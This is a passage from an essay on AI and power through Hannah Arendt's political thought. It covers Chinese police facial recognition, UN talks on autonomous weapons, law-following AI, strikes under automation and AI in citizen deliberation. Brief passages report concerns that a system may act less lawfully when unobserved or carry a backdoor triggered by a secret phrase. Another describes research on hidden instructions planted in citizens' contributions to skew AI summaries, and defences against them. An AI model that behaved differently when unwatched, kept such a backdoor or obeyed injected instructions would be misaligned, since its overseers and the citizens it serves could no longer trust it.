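The evidence about police work is better. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China, where local police forces have bought it on a large scale. In 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province signed a contract for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Beraja and colleagues searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. They compared these with 9,267 protests, political demands and threats that news sources reported between 2014 and 2020.

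They found that unrest leads police to buy more facial-recognition AI. When a prefecture, the level of government below a province, had one standard deviation more unrest (standard deviation is a common measure of how much figures vary), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of it in the following quarter. This alone doesn't show that the unrest caused the purchases, since a booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology.

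Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but presumably gives the police no other reason to buy software. An algorithm chose the combinations of conditions, such as thunder and poor visibility, that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. This method gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

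Whether the purchases reduce later protest was harder to measure, because police buy more of the technology where they have had trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues looked instead at what happened when the weather favoured unrest. Such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where the police had one standard deviation more AI. Where they had more AI and high-resolution cameras together, it had at most half as much effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't just a sign of modern local government.

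In average weather, extra AI made almost no difference to the amount of unrest, so the estimate of a quarter doesn't mean that there was a quarter less protest. Prefectures with more of both AI and cameras had more unrest, perhaps because places with frequent protests bought the most. The estimate is also imprecise. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it was significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

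Their most interesting finding for Arendt's question is that a year after police departments bought facial recognition, the departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. The cameras seem to have taken over part of the work of patrolmen, and perhaps of informers, but the police still needed people to interpret the results and make arrests. So the regime may need fewer people to watch the population, which would make it easier to choose them for their loyalty.

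### How far have armies got?

Armed forces are still a long way from Arendt's push button. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few cases in conflict zones, but not widely. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) mentions growing alarm about autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. These weapons would also be of limited use to a secret police force, because they can't search a flat or question a suspect's neighbours.

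On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the 128 states in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to develop rules for autonomous weapons within two years. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, said they would start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and the agreement doesn't settle whether they will be. Any one member can block the result, because the convention works by consensus.

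Even binding rules might not cover the case that worried Arendt. The convention applies to armed conflict and excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless the new instrument has a wider scope, a government could comply with it and send machines against its own demonstrators. Human rights law would still forbid the government to massacre them.

### Mechanics and rivals

A tyrant with a robot army would still need people to build, program and repair it. Roger Berkowitz grants this in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), where he treats drones as prototypes of Arendt's robot soldiers. But he thinks programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than people who arrest and kill dissenters can.

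Mechanics who refuse to work also take much longer to stop a government than soldiers who refuse to fire. When soldiers in Budapest refused to fire, the effect was immediate. The Islamic Republic of Iran kept some of the shah's American F-14 fighters flying for more than forty years after the United States stopped supplying parts, partly by using smuggled and home-made ones. An army of drones that needed constant software updates might not last as long, but it would only have to work for one night to clear a square.

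Other people will have machines too, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree that rivals could keep each other in check if everybody had access to the same AI, but they doubt that everybody will. Training the best systems is becoming so expensive that few organisations can afford it, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead. Governments might also merge the leading projects for security reasons.

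Rivalry may restrain rulers without making them more dependent on their subjects. Two warlords with robot armies might leave each other alone for decades, and neither would need their subjects' consent. They would resemble Arendt's slaveholders, who had to stay on good terms with one another but not with their slaves.

### Machines that refuse

Engineers could also build machines that refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require this of AI agents in sensitive government jobs. An aspiring dictator now needs soldiers, police and bureaucrats, who may not cooperate. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this "imperfectly loyal human workforce" an important safeguard against tyranny, and they fear that governments will replace it with "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their superiors and have no duty to the law. They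 quote an American official who said in early 2025 that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team ultimately wanted to replace the government's human workforce with machines.

O'Keefe and colleagues make an argument close to Arendt's but put more weight on punishment. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that they build on the ordinary law of agency, which assumes that someone acting for another person remains answerable for his own crimes. The risk of prison gives an official a reason to refuse criminal orders, but software can't be imprisoned.

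O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who will go blind unless he takes a medicine every day. After he is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI system, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the system isn't a person in law, the medical staff believed the note, and the state in this example is immune. They conclude that such a system should never get the job unless it already follows the law reliably.

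O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress could make this a condition of funding, requiring agencies to show that their AI agents pass a law-following test before deploying them. Today's systems probably know enough law for this to be feasible. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its o3 model got several A+ grades in 2025.

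An AI system that knows the law may still break it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that a system behaves just as lawfully when nobody is watching, or that it has no backdoor that lets someone switch off its restraints with a secret phrase. Governments may deploy such systems before anyone has an answer. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, and notes that the prediction hasn't come true.

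The laws themselves may also be inadequate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. For instance, a law written to let a police officer watch somebody in the street might also permit a system that watches everybody. The facial recognition that Chinese police use may well be legal in China.

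### Refusing an order and withdrawing support

If every police robot refused every unlawful order, citizens would be safer in one way than they are with human police, because a ruler couldn't turn to a more willing unit. When Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the demonstrators in Beijing, the party found other commanders.

But the order given to Xu may well have been lawful. China's constitution allowed the government to impose martial law on parts of Beijing, so a law-following machine would probably have obeyed. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt took seriously Eichmann's claim that he had obeyed the law and not merely orders, because Hitler's word had the force of law in Nazi Germany. O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring AI agents to follow core parts of constitutional and criminal law, which an American president can't rewrite alone. That would help against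 a sudden coup, but much less against a government that already controls the legislature and the courts.

Soldiers can also change their minds, as the first troops sent into Beijing did when the crowds argued with them. Engineers will try hard to prevent this in a machine, because if demonstrators could talk a police robot out of its orders, bank robbers could too. The engineers therefore have to decide in advance what it will refuse. Soldiers who change sides can also bring their weapons with them, as they did in Budapest, whereas a machine that refuses an order just stops.

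*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that a machine that refuses an order disobeys its user, even if somebody programmed it to refuse. That seems right, and such a refusal is enough to stop a general or a president who only uses the machine. It doesn't stop a ruler who controls the company that makes the machine, because he can order the company to remove its ability to refuse.

In Arendt's terms, a refusal built into the machines is therefore more like a law or a court than a soldier who withdraws his support. People acting together can create it, and it may restrain a ruler even when they are not acting, but like any institution, it lasts only while people uphold it. If a ruler wanted to get rid of it, the engineers, auditors and legislators responsible for the machines would have to refuse him. There would be far fewer of them than the soldiers the machines replaced, and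 demonstrators would not meet them in the street.

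## What happens to people's leverage when machines do the work?

Most ordinary people get their leverage from their jobs, because when they stop working, employers lose money and governments lose tax revenue. If machines do those jobs, that leverage should shrink. Whether power in Arendt's sense would also shrink is less clear, because she didn't think working side by side was enough to count as acting in concert.

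### Labor and the labor movement

In *The Human Condition*, Arendt argues that someone who labors is alone with his body and the need to keep it alive, even in a crowd. Men hauling on a rope fall into a common rhythm, and the work feels lighter because each stops noticing that he is a separate person. She compares this to soldiers marching in step and calls such togetherness antipolitical because it rests on sameness, whereas action needs people who differ. If she is right, having a machine do the hauling doesn't in itself take away any power.

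Arendt thought history confirmed this, since there had been strikingly few serious slave rebellions. That is a poor argument, because slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804. One of her own footnotes also gives evidence against it. The Roman senate once considered making slaves dress alike to distinguish them from citizens, but dropped the idea because the slaves would have recognised one another and realised their potential power. The senators evidently thought that people who labored could act together.

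Arendt wrote that the European working class was responsible for one of the most glorious chapters of recent history, between 1848 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956. To reconcile this praise with her view of labor, she distinguished the trade unions from the labor movement's political side. The unions fought for their members' interests and repeatedly succeeded. The political movement wanted a new form of government by people's councils, and it was defeated every time. Its members were workers, but Arendt called their economic activity "incidental". They had entered public life before they had a secure place in society, and injustice moved them more than the burden of labor did. She expected their political role to end once workers became jobholders like everybody else.

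"Incidental" seems too weak a word for the part jobs play in people's power. After Soviet tanks retook Budapest in November 1956, workers' councils organised strikes from the factories, and János Kádár's new government negotiated with them for several weeks before arresting their leaders. Armed resistance was over, but the government still needed coal and working factories. The workers' jobs had given them a place to meet and labour to withhold, even if Arendt was right that neither is the same as power.

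### Free time

Arendt's work supports a hopeful view of automation. She notes that freedom from labor is not new and was once a firmly established privilege of the few. Greek citizens had time for politics because slaves did much of the work. Aristotle remarked that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. If machines did the work, everyone might have the leisure of a rich Athenian without forcing others to work for them.

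In the prologue to *The Human Condition*, however, Arendt was much gloomier. She thought automation would probably empty the factories within a few decades, and she compared this to a fairy-tale wish that comes true only when it can do no good. She believed modern people valued labor so highly that even presidents and prime ministers thought of their offices as jobs, and that no class remained that knew what free time was for. She foresaw "a society of laborers without labor" and thought nothing could be worse.

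Arendt was wrong about the timing, but the unemployed villagers of Marienthal fit her gloomy view quite well, since they used their library less even though they had more free time. The hopeful view has a different weakness, because even in Athens, some people's place in politics depended partly on the city's need for them. Many citizens were too poor to live off slaves, and they rowed the city's warships. An anonymous critic of the democracy, now known as the Old Oligarch, conceded that it was fair for the poor to have more say than the rich because their rowing made the city strong. The richer citizens had free time, but they were also masters of their own households. Someone who lives on payments from whoever owns the machines would have as much free time but would depend on the owners.

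### How many replaceable workers defeat a strike?

Strikers give up their wages to make their employer lose more than they do. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an online forum, says industrialisation made this easier by bringing large numbers of workers together in cities and in organisations that the economy depended on. The threat of a strike is weak if output hardly falls when people stop working, which is why Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce unions' leverage.

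Suppose a complete stoppage costs a warehouse company $1 million a day, and its workers can hold out for 40 days. They want a raise that would cost the company $10 million over the life of the contract. If nobody replaces them, the company stands to lose $40 million, so it should settle. If machines can do a share *r* of the strikers' work, the company stands to lose only $40 million × (1 − *r*). It has no financial reason to settle once that falls to $10 million, which happens when *r* reaches 75%. In general, the strike fails when

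*r* ≥ 1 − *C* / (*L* × *T*),

where *C* is the cost of giving in, *L* is the daily loss from a complete stoppage and *T* is the number of days the strikers can last. If the raise would cost $30 million, machines need to do only 25% of the work. So no fixed share of replaceable workers defeats every strike, and automation will defeat ambitious demands first.

The formula assumes that each worker who stays away costs the company about the same. If only 20 of 1,000 workers can repair the one conveyor that carries all the goods, a strike by those 20 would close the warehouse even if machines did the other 98% of the work. But the company would then have a strong reason to automate the repairs.

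An employer may also keep fighting even when a strike costs more than the raise would. On 3 August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers, most of the workforce, walked out for higher pay and a shorter working week. Federal employees had no right to strike, and President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. He dismissed more than 11,000 who did not. The aviation authorities cut flights and staffed the control towers with supervisors, military controllers and the controllers who had stayed at work. Most flights were soon running again, and the union lost its legal status that October.

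The government needed years to train enough new controllers to replace the strikers, but it needed only enough substitutes to keep a reduced service going. Breaking the strike probably cost more than meeting the union's demands would have. But giving in might have encouraged other federal employees to strike, so conceding could have cost much more than the controllers' raise.

AI gives employers a new kind of substitute for striking workers. In July 2024, American performers who provide voices and movements for video games went on strike, mainly over AI. A company that has recorded an actor can use AI to generate new lines in her voice, so it could use her earlier work to help break her strike. The performers stayed on strike for almost eleven months. In July 2025, about 95% of those voting in their union, SAG-AFTRA, approved a contract that raised pay by just over 15% immediately and by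 3% in each of the next three Novembers. Companies now need a performer's informed consent to use a digital replica of her, and she can suspend that consent during a strike.

That last contract term is unusual because it protects the performers' ability to strike again, which keeps *r* down in the formula. But a performer can withhold only her own voice, so the term does much less to stop a company from using a synthetic voice that resembles nobody.

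### Whom has AI replaced so far?

Most workers don't seem to have lost this leverage yet. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. It found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

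Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

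Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, the gap is smaller after accounting for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Higher interest rates are another possible cause, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions studies that found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain.

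The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. If AI is responsible, this matters for leverage, because workers who hear that they will lose their jobs can still strike, but a graduate whom nobody hires has no work to withhold. She may also never meet the people who would have been hired with her. A union could lose its future members this way without any dismissals to fight.

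### Governments that don't need taxpayers

Governments need people's work too, because most of them are funded largely by taxes on what people earn and spend. In 2025, writers on AI began to warn of an "intelligence curse", named after the "resource curse" that is supposed to afflict countries rich in oil. They argued that states build schools and protect free speech partly because educated, free people produce more for them to tax. A state that got most of its money from AI companies would lose this incentive, so it might stop investing in its people. AI could be worse than oil in this respect, because it doesn't run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers that even an oil state needs.

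*Position (2026)*, a paper that proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process, makes the same comparison. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that live off oil while most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world. Equatorial Guinea, also an autocracy with about as much resource income per person, still had a rate of 109 in 2010. So rulers who don't need to tax their people may neglect them or look after them rather well.

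The research on the resource curse most relevant to citizens' leverage examines whether oil keeps autocrats in office. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with larger oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, inside and outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but crops did not. One possible reason is that people who pay little tax demand less say in government. Ross also considered whether rulers spend oil money on buying support or on their security forces, and whether growth from oil fails to bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy.

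The argument about taxes is closest to the intelligence curse. It comes from the history of England and France, where people demanded representation when kings tried to raise taxes. But Ross also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes had led to such demands in the Middle East.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea of a resource curse in 2011. Countries that rely on oil may differ from others in ways that would have made them authoritarian anyway, so Haber and Menaldo examined whether individual countries became less democratic as they relied more on natural resources, using data going back as far as 1800. They found no resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they thought at most eight might have suffered from one.

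Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and agreed with them about the period before the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with more than $500 of oil income per person as producers, the others were five times as likely to become democratic. They also pointed out that Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 countries without comparing them to countries that had no such wealth. The oil states had become slightly more democratic over time, but the others had become much more so.

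They attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few large foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil produced in the developing world. Then governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts, and the profit went to the governments instead.

If this explanation is right, AI is still at the earlier stage. Its revenue goes mainly to companies, and governments still depend heavily on taxing people. A token tax could help a state support people who lose their jobs, but if it became the state's main income, it would create the condition that Andersen and Ross blame for the curse. *Position* urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to care about citizens. Passing it early would help only if citizens could still influence how later governments spent the money.

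The evidence also applies more to autocracies than to democracies. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that sudden gains from natural resources had no effect on the political system in democracies. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that what looked like a global curse grew out of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa. On this evidence, AI revenue seems more likely to help an existing autocrat than to turn a settled democracy into an autocracy. But no oil state could do without human workers to the extent imagined in the intelligence curse.

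### People whom rulers still have to heed

Eibl and Hertog argue that some oil states were generous and others neglectful because only some rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to take over the central government, as Oman's did in the 1960s and 1970s. Oil made it easier for these rulers to pay for both welfare and security. In their comparison of many countries, oil-rich states facing such movements had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher in the following 15 years than oil-rich states without them. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements had no such effect, and neither did movements in countries without oil.

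This is fairly good evidence that people can matter to a ruler who doesn't need their taxes, provided they can organise. Eibl and Hertog didn't expect brief protests to have the same effect, because rulers respond to organisations that last, a difference Arendt would have recognised. But the rulers were buying off their opponents to avoid sharing control with them, partly because repression can fail when security forces defect, so a ruler with automated police would have less reason to be generous.

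Pensioners in democracies have got their way by gentler means, and without the threat of a strike. In 1988, the United States Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and made better-off pensioners pay extra for it. In August 1989, angry pensioners in Chicago blocked the car of Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the committee responsible for taxes, and he got out and fled on foot. Congress repealed most of the law that November.

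They had votes, free time and a shared grievance. Arendt might have dismissed them as a pressure group. But they had spent their lives in what she called a society of laborers and still found something to do together once their own labor was over, which gives some reason to doubt her gloomiest prediction.

But pensioners are only a partial guide to a society without work. The people who pay for their benefits have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas the owners of AI companies might never expect to need unemployment payments. Votes also matter only if the people in office respect the result. Qureshi reports that Rose Hadshar, one of the researchers behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, worries that elections and the threat of strikes could formally survive but lose their effect, because a small elite would no longer need people to carry out its projects. A government that stopped paying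 pensions today would probably lose the next election. To stay in office anyway, it would need police willing to keep the winners out, or machines that would do it instead.

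## What is lost when AI deliberates for citizens?

The Chicago pensioners got their way because they knew what they wanted and could vote against anyone who refused it. In *On Revolution*, Arendt said that voters who press their private interests on a representative in this way are like blackmailers, and she contrasted their influence with the power that comes from acting and deliberating together. She conceded that representatives can look after people's interests, which others can work out from a person's circumstances. But she thought nobody could represent people's opinions, because under party government most of them never had a chance to form any.

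### Opinions and moods

Arendt thought that people form opinions by discussing a question openly with others who see it differently, and that where they can't do this, they have only moods. A tenant might come down to the laundry room angry about the cold and wanting to sue. There she hears from a neighbour who can't afford a lawyer and another whose baby has been ill since the boiler failed, and by the end of the evening she favours paying the rent into a separate account. A pollster who rang her that morning couldn't have recorded this opinion, because she hadn't formed it yet.

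Arendt thought unanimity was as bad for opinions as silence. When everybody agrees, people don't hear the variety of views they need to form their own, and the few who dissent tend merely to oppose whatever the majority says.

This is overstated, since plenty of people leave a meeting with the same considered view they brought to it. Arendt could answer that they have probably already argued about it at home or at work. But then a good survey could record the opinions those arguments produced, so her objection to counting opinions is strongest where people rarely discuss politics.

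Arendt explained in *Truth and Politics* (1967) that forming an opinion also requires imagining how a question looks to people who aren't there. She called this representing them, but it doesn't mean sharing their feelings or counting how many hold each view. The tenant asks what she herself would think if she lived on the top floor or owned the building. The more of these standpoints she keeps in mind, the better her opinion will be, provided she can set her own interests aside.

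She can even do this alone, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that opinions come from discussion. Perhaps she needs other people mainly to inform her imagination, since someone who has never listened to her upstairs neighbour will imagine that neighbour's view badly. *Re-thinking Judgment and Opinion as Political Speech in Hannah Arendt's Political Thought* adds that judgment, for Arendt, is also something people offer one another in public speech.

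An AI system could help the tenant by describing how the strike looks to a pensioner or to the landlord's bank. It can't do her thinking for her, since Arendt insists that each person does this in her own identity. If an AI agent argues on her behalf, it represents her to other people, and she no longer has to represent their standpoints in her own mind.

### Wards and councils

If Arendt was right, citizens need places where they can form opinions together. She thought the American constitution had given the people power without giving them such places, apart from the ballot box. Thomas Jefferson came to the same conclusion late in life. He wanted to divide the counties into wards small enough for every citizen to take part in government in person, not only on election day.

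Nobody carried out his plan, but revolutionaries who had mostly never heard of it kept setting up something similar. Arendt lists Paris in 1871, Russia in 1905 and 1917, Germany in 1918 and 1919, and Hungary in 1956. In Budapest, neighbours, students, soldiers and the writers who met in coffee houses all formed councils, which began within days to coordinate through higher councils.

The deputies on these higher councils stood in for absent people, so Arendt can't have objected to representation in itself. But their fellow members had chosen them for their judgment and integrity. A deputy then had to form an opinion among new equals, and might come home having changed her mind. Arendt contrasted this with party programmes, which leave ordinary people nothing to do but carry out what the experts have decided.

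Arendt admitted that the councils failed whenever they tried to manage factories, and blamed them for confusing politics with administration. But the two are harder to separate than she suggests. Closing a clinic to save money is an administrative matter, but it also decides who will have to travel for treatment, which is a political one.

### A machine that drafts agreements

Habermas's theory of communication inspired the best-known experiment with AI in deliberation. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested the "Habermas Machine" on small groups in Britain, who considered questions such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Each member wrote down an opinion. The system drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, the members criticised them, and the system revised its draft. Tessler and colleagues had trained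 it to maximise the group's approval.

The experiments had 5,734 participants. Tessler and colleagues found that people modestly preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators (about 56% to 44%) and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The statements gave dissenting views a prominent place instead of repeating what the majority thought. Groups were less divided after using the system, but not after their members simply shared opinions.

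These are good results for anyone who wants people to agree on a text. Arendt would have been less pleased that the groups converged, because she valued differences of opinion, but people who want to act together have to settle on something. For her, a more serious problem is that the members wrote to the machine and not to each other. Nobody had to answer a neighbour's objection or decide whether to trust her. If forty tenants endorsed a statement this way, they would know what they agreed on but have little idea who would still be withholding rent in January. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the findings and similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democratic participation depends.

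Other systems help people hear one another without writing their conclusions for them. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, mentions automatic translation, which lets people debate without a common language, and the Taiwanese platform vTaiwan, which uses machine learning to sort thousands of comments on a proposal. Citizens and officials can then see where people agree and concentrate on what they still dispute. Taiwan has used vTaiwan to work out rules for ride-sharing services, among other things. On Arendt's account, tools like these leave people's power intact and may add to it, because more people can join the same argument while still conducting it themselves.

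### Who sifts the opinions?

Public bodies have also begun to use AI to summarise what people say. In 2024, a civic assembly on youth homelessness met in Deschutes County, Oregon. Such assemblies usually deliberate behind closed doors, but according to Sorota, this one used AI to record and analyse the discussions so that the organisers could share highlights with the public if the members agreed. In 2025, Washington, D.C., used a platform called Deliberation.io to support public discussion.

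Arendt thought somebody has to sift opinions, because people produce an endless variety of them and some are merely eccentric. She admired the American founders for creating the Senate to do this. But she insisted that the work takes a group, because no one person, however wise, is equal to it. A county that left the job to one AI system would be relying on a single sifter, and if hundreds of counties used the same system, they would all miss the same things.

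Participants could also manipulate the summary. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulated attacks in which someone hides instructions to the AI in their own contribution, for example to play down the other side's views. A human clerk who found such instructions in a letter would not follow them. Gudiño-Rosero also tested ways to make the systems more resistant.

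The members in Deschutes County faced less risk, because they had talked to each other before the system summarised anything and could tell if it misrepresented them. A summary is more dangerous when officials read it instead of meeting people, because the speakers may never see it and so can't correct its mistakes.

### Sending an agent

Some researchers want AI to speak for citizens who don't take part, an idea they call "augmented democracy". Gudiño-Rosero's thesis develops "digital twins", language models that learn a person's political preferences and act as her assistant or representative. He used an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. After training on some of these choices, the models predicted the others more accurately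 than the simple rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's.

A digital twin can show that a Bolsonaro voter likes one of Lula's proposals, which a ballot can't. But it predicts what she would choose now, which in Arendt's terms may be only a mood. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* likewise argues that even if AI correctly identified people's judgments, nothing would ensure that they had formed them by deliberating.

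Agents that debate each other might seem to answer this objection. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 people, recruited to resemble the American population, to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each participant tried three methods. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other citizens. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took her place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed her and wrote the budget on its own.

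On average, participants rated their satisfaction with joining the discussion at 7.6 out of 10, with sending an agent at 6.9 and with the single system at 6.1. They rated the first two about equally fair. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt hers had been "steamrolled".

Their own views also changed. Participants who joined the discussion moved an average of 15.4 percentage points of the budget, compared with 13.9 when they sent an agent. The difference is statistically significant but small, which counts somewhat against the view that people must attend a debate to learn from it. However, even the participants who attended talked only to AI, so the experiment can't show what people lose when they stop deliberating with each other. Participants split evenly when Anthis and colleagues asked whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans.

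Before involving real people, Anthis and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 budget discussions in which AI also simulated the citizens. An agent had more influence if its citizen told it to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Of the five models they tested, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least. People who could afford a better agent, or knew how to instruct it, might therefore have more influence.

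In another 1,000 simulated discussions, the agents drafted rules for AI swarms, which are large groups of agents working together, and did not have to divide a fixed budget. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. This result fits fairly well with Arendt's view that people would hardly need to speak to one another if they were copies of a single model.

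### The empty chair

The best argument for agents is that most citizens can't attend anyway. A nurse on night shifts will miss the public meeting about her local clinic, and so will a father with nobody to mind his children. Without agents, they realistically wouldn't take part at all. The people who do turn up tend to have more free time, education and confidence. Anthis and colleagues add that an agent could attend far more discussions than any person, including technical ones that would require months of training.

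Arendt has a poor answer to this. She expected only a minority to care enough about public affairs to join a council, and she accepted that this would end general suffrage, because only those who took part would have a say. She thought the others would have excluded themselves, and she valued their freedom to stay out of politics. But the nurse is absent because she is at work, so she hasn't excluded herself.

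Citizens' assemblies offer a better answer. Ireland chooses the members of its assemblies at random, and one assembly helped prepare the referendum that repealed the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion. Random selection makes it harder for confident people with free time to dominate, and a government can pay members for their time and provide childcare. But these assemblies are expensive, and very few citizens get a place.

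Arendt thought other people could represent someone's interests, but not that person's opinions. This distinction leaves room for agents between these assemblies and the empty chair. An agent reports an interest when it tells the meeting that the nurse can't reach a clinic that closes at five. It also helps those present imagine a standpoint they might have overlooked. They can question the agent much as they would a witness, and then make up their own minds.

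Even this modest job may be difficult. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) found that three language models, by default, internally represent a person almost entirely as an independent individual and not as someone with a civic role. All three models are small and old, so newer ones may do better. But an agent with this bias might represent the nurse's interests as a patient and leave out what she knows about how the clinic works.

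People lose much more if the agents make the decision. The tenants' agents could agree on a rent strike overnight, but no tenant would have promised her neighbours anything or heard the argument that might have changed her mind. If councils got used to hearing from agents, they might also stop holding meetings at times when nurses can come.

### Rule by Nobody

Officials could also use AI. A resident's AI agent might complain to the city about a fine, and the city's system might reject the complaint without anyone at the city reading it.

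In *On Violence*, Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", because it is an intricate system of offices in which citizens can hold no one responsible. She reasoned that if a tyrant is a ruler who doesn't have to account for what he does, then bureaucracy is the worst tyranny of all, since there isn't even anyone to ask. People must still obey its decisions, but they have nobody to argue with, take their grievances to or exert their power on. She thought this helped to explain the student rebellions of the 1960s, and that it made violence more attractive. She also quoted the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov's warning that an "artificial brain" might give rulers advice aimed at abstract problems instead of human objectives.

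Arendt exaggerated when she described the bureaucracy of 1970 as "rule by Nobody". She had already argued that a court can ask a cog in the Nazi bureaucracy why he became one. An ordinary tax office is full of people who might bend a rule, leak a file or later have to explain themselves in court. If AI replaces them, her description becomes more accurate than it was then.

AI may fit it less well in one respect, though. A patient chatbot can be easier to argue with than an impatient clerk, and it can record a grievance and explain the rule. But as Sorota puts it, "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". Arendt also wanted citizens to be able to put pressure on whoever governs them, and they can't embarrass a chatbot by protesting.

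Many offices will probably keep a person to approve the system's recommendations. In *The Machine Cannot Think From Your Place*, Howarth fears that this person will have time only to agree, and will be there mainly to take the blame. The supplier can say that the client made the final decision, and the official can say that he followed the system's advice.

Whether anyone is ruling depends on who controls the AI system. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) uses control as the test for who holds power, meaning power over others rather than Arendt's kind. If the people who deploy a system effectively control it, they hold the power and the system is their tool. If the system has learned its own rules and works too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to control, it may itself be exercising power. So a minister who can correct a benefits system or switch it off is still ruling, even if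 he blames the software. Arendt's phrase "rule by nobody" fully applies only when no minister can do either.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had not reached that point. Sorota describes it as an early case of automated government, in which the authorities falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. An algorithm helped choose whom to investigate, but officials made the accusations, and a harsh law let them demand all the money back over small mistakes. Much of the damage therefore came from the kind of offices Arendt had in mind. For years, many parents couldn't find out what they had supposedly done wrong. Some eventually got help from a lawyer, journalists and members of parliament, and in January 2021 the whole government resigned. Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election, and he stayed in office.

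## Does coordination arranged by AI count as acting in concert?

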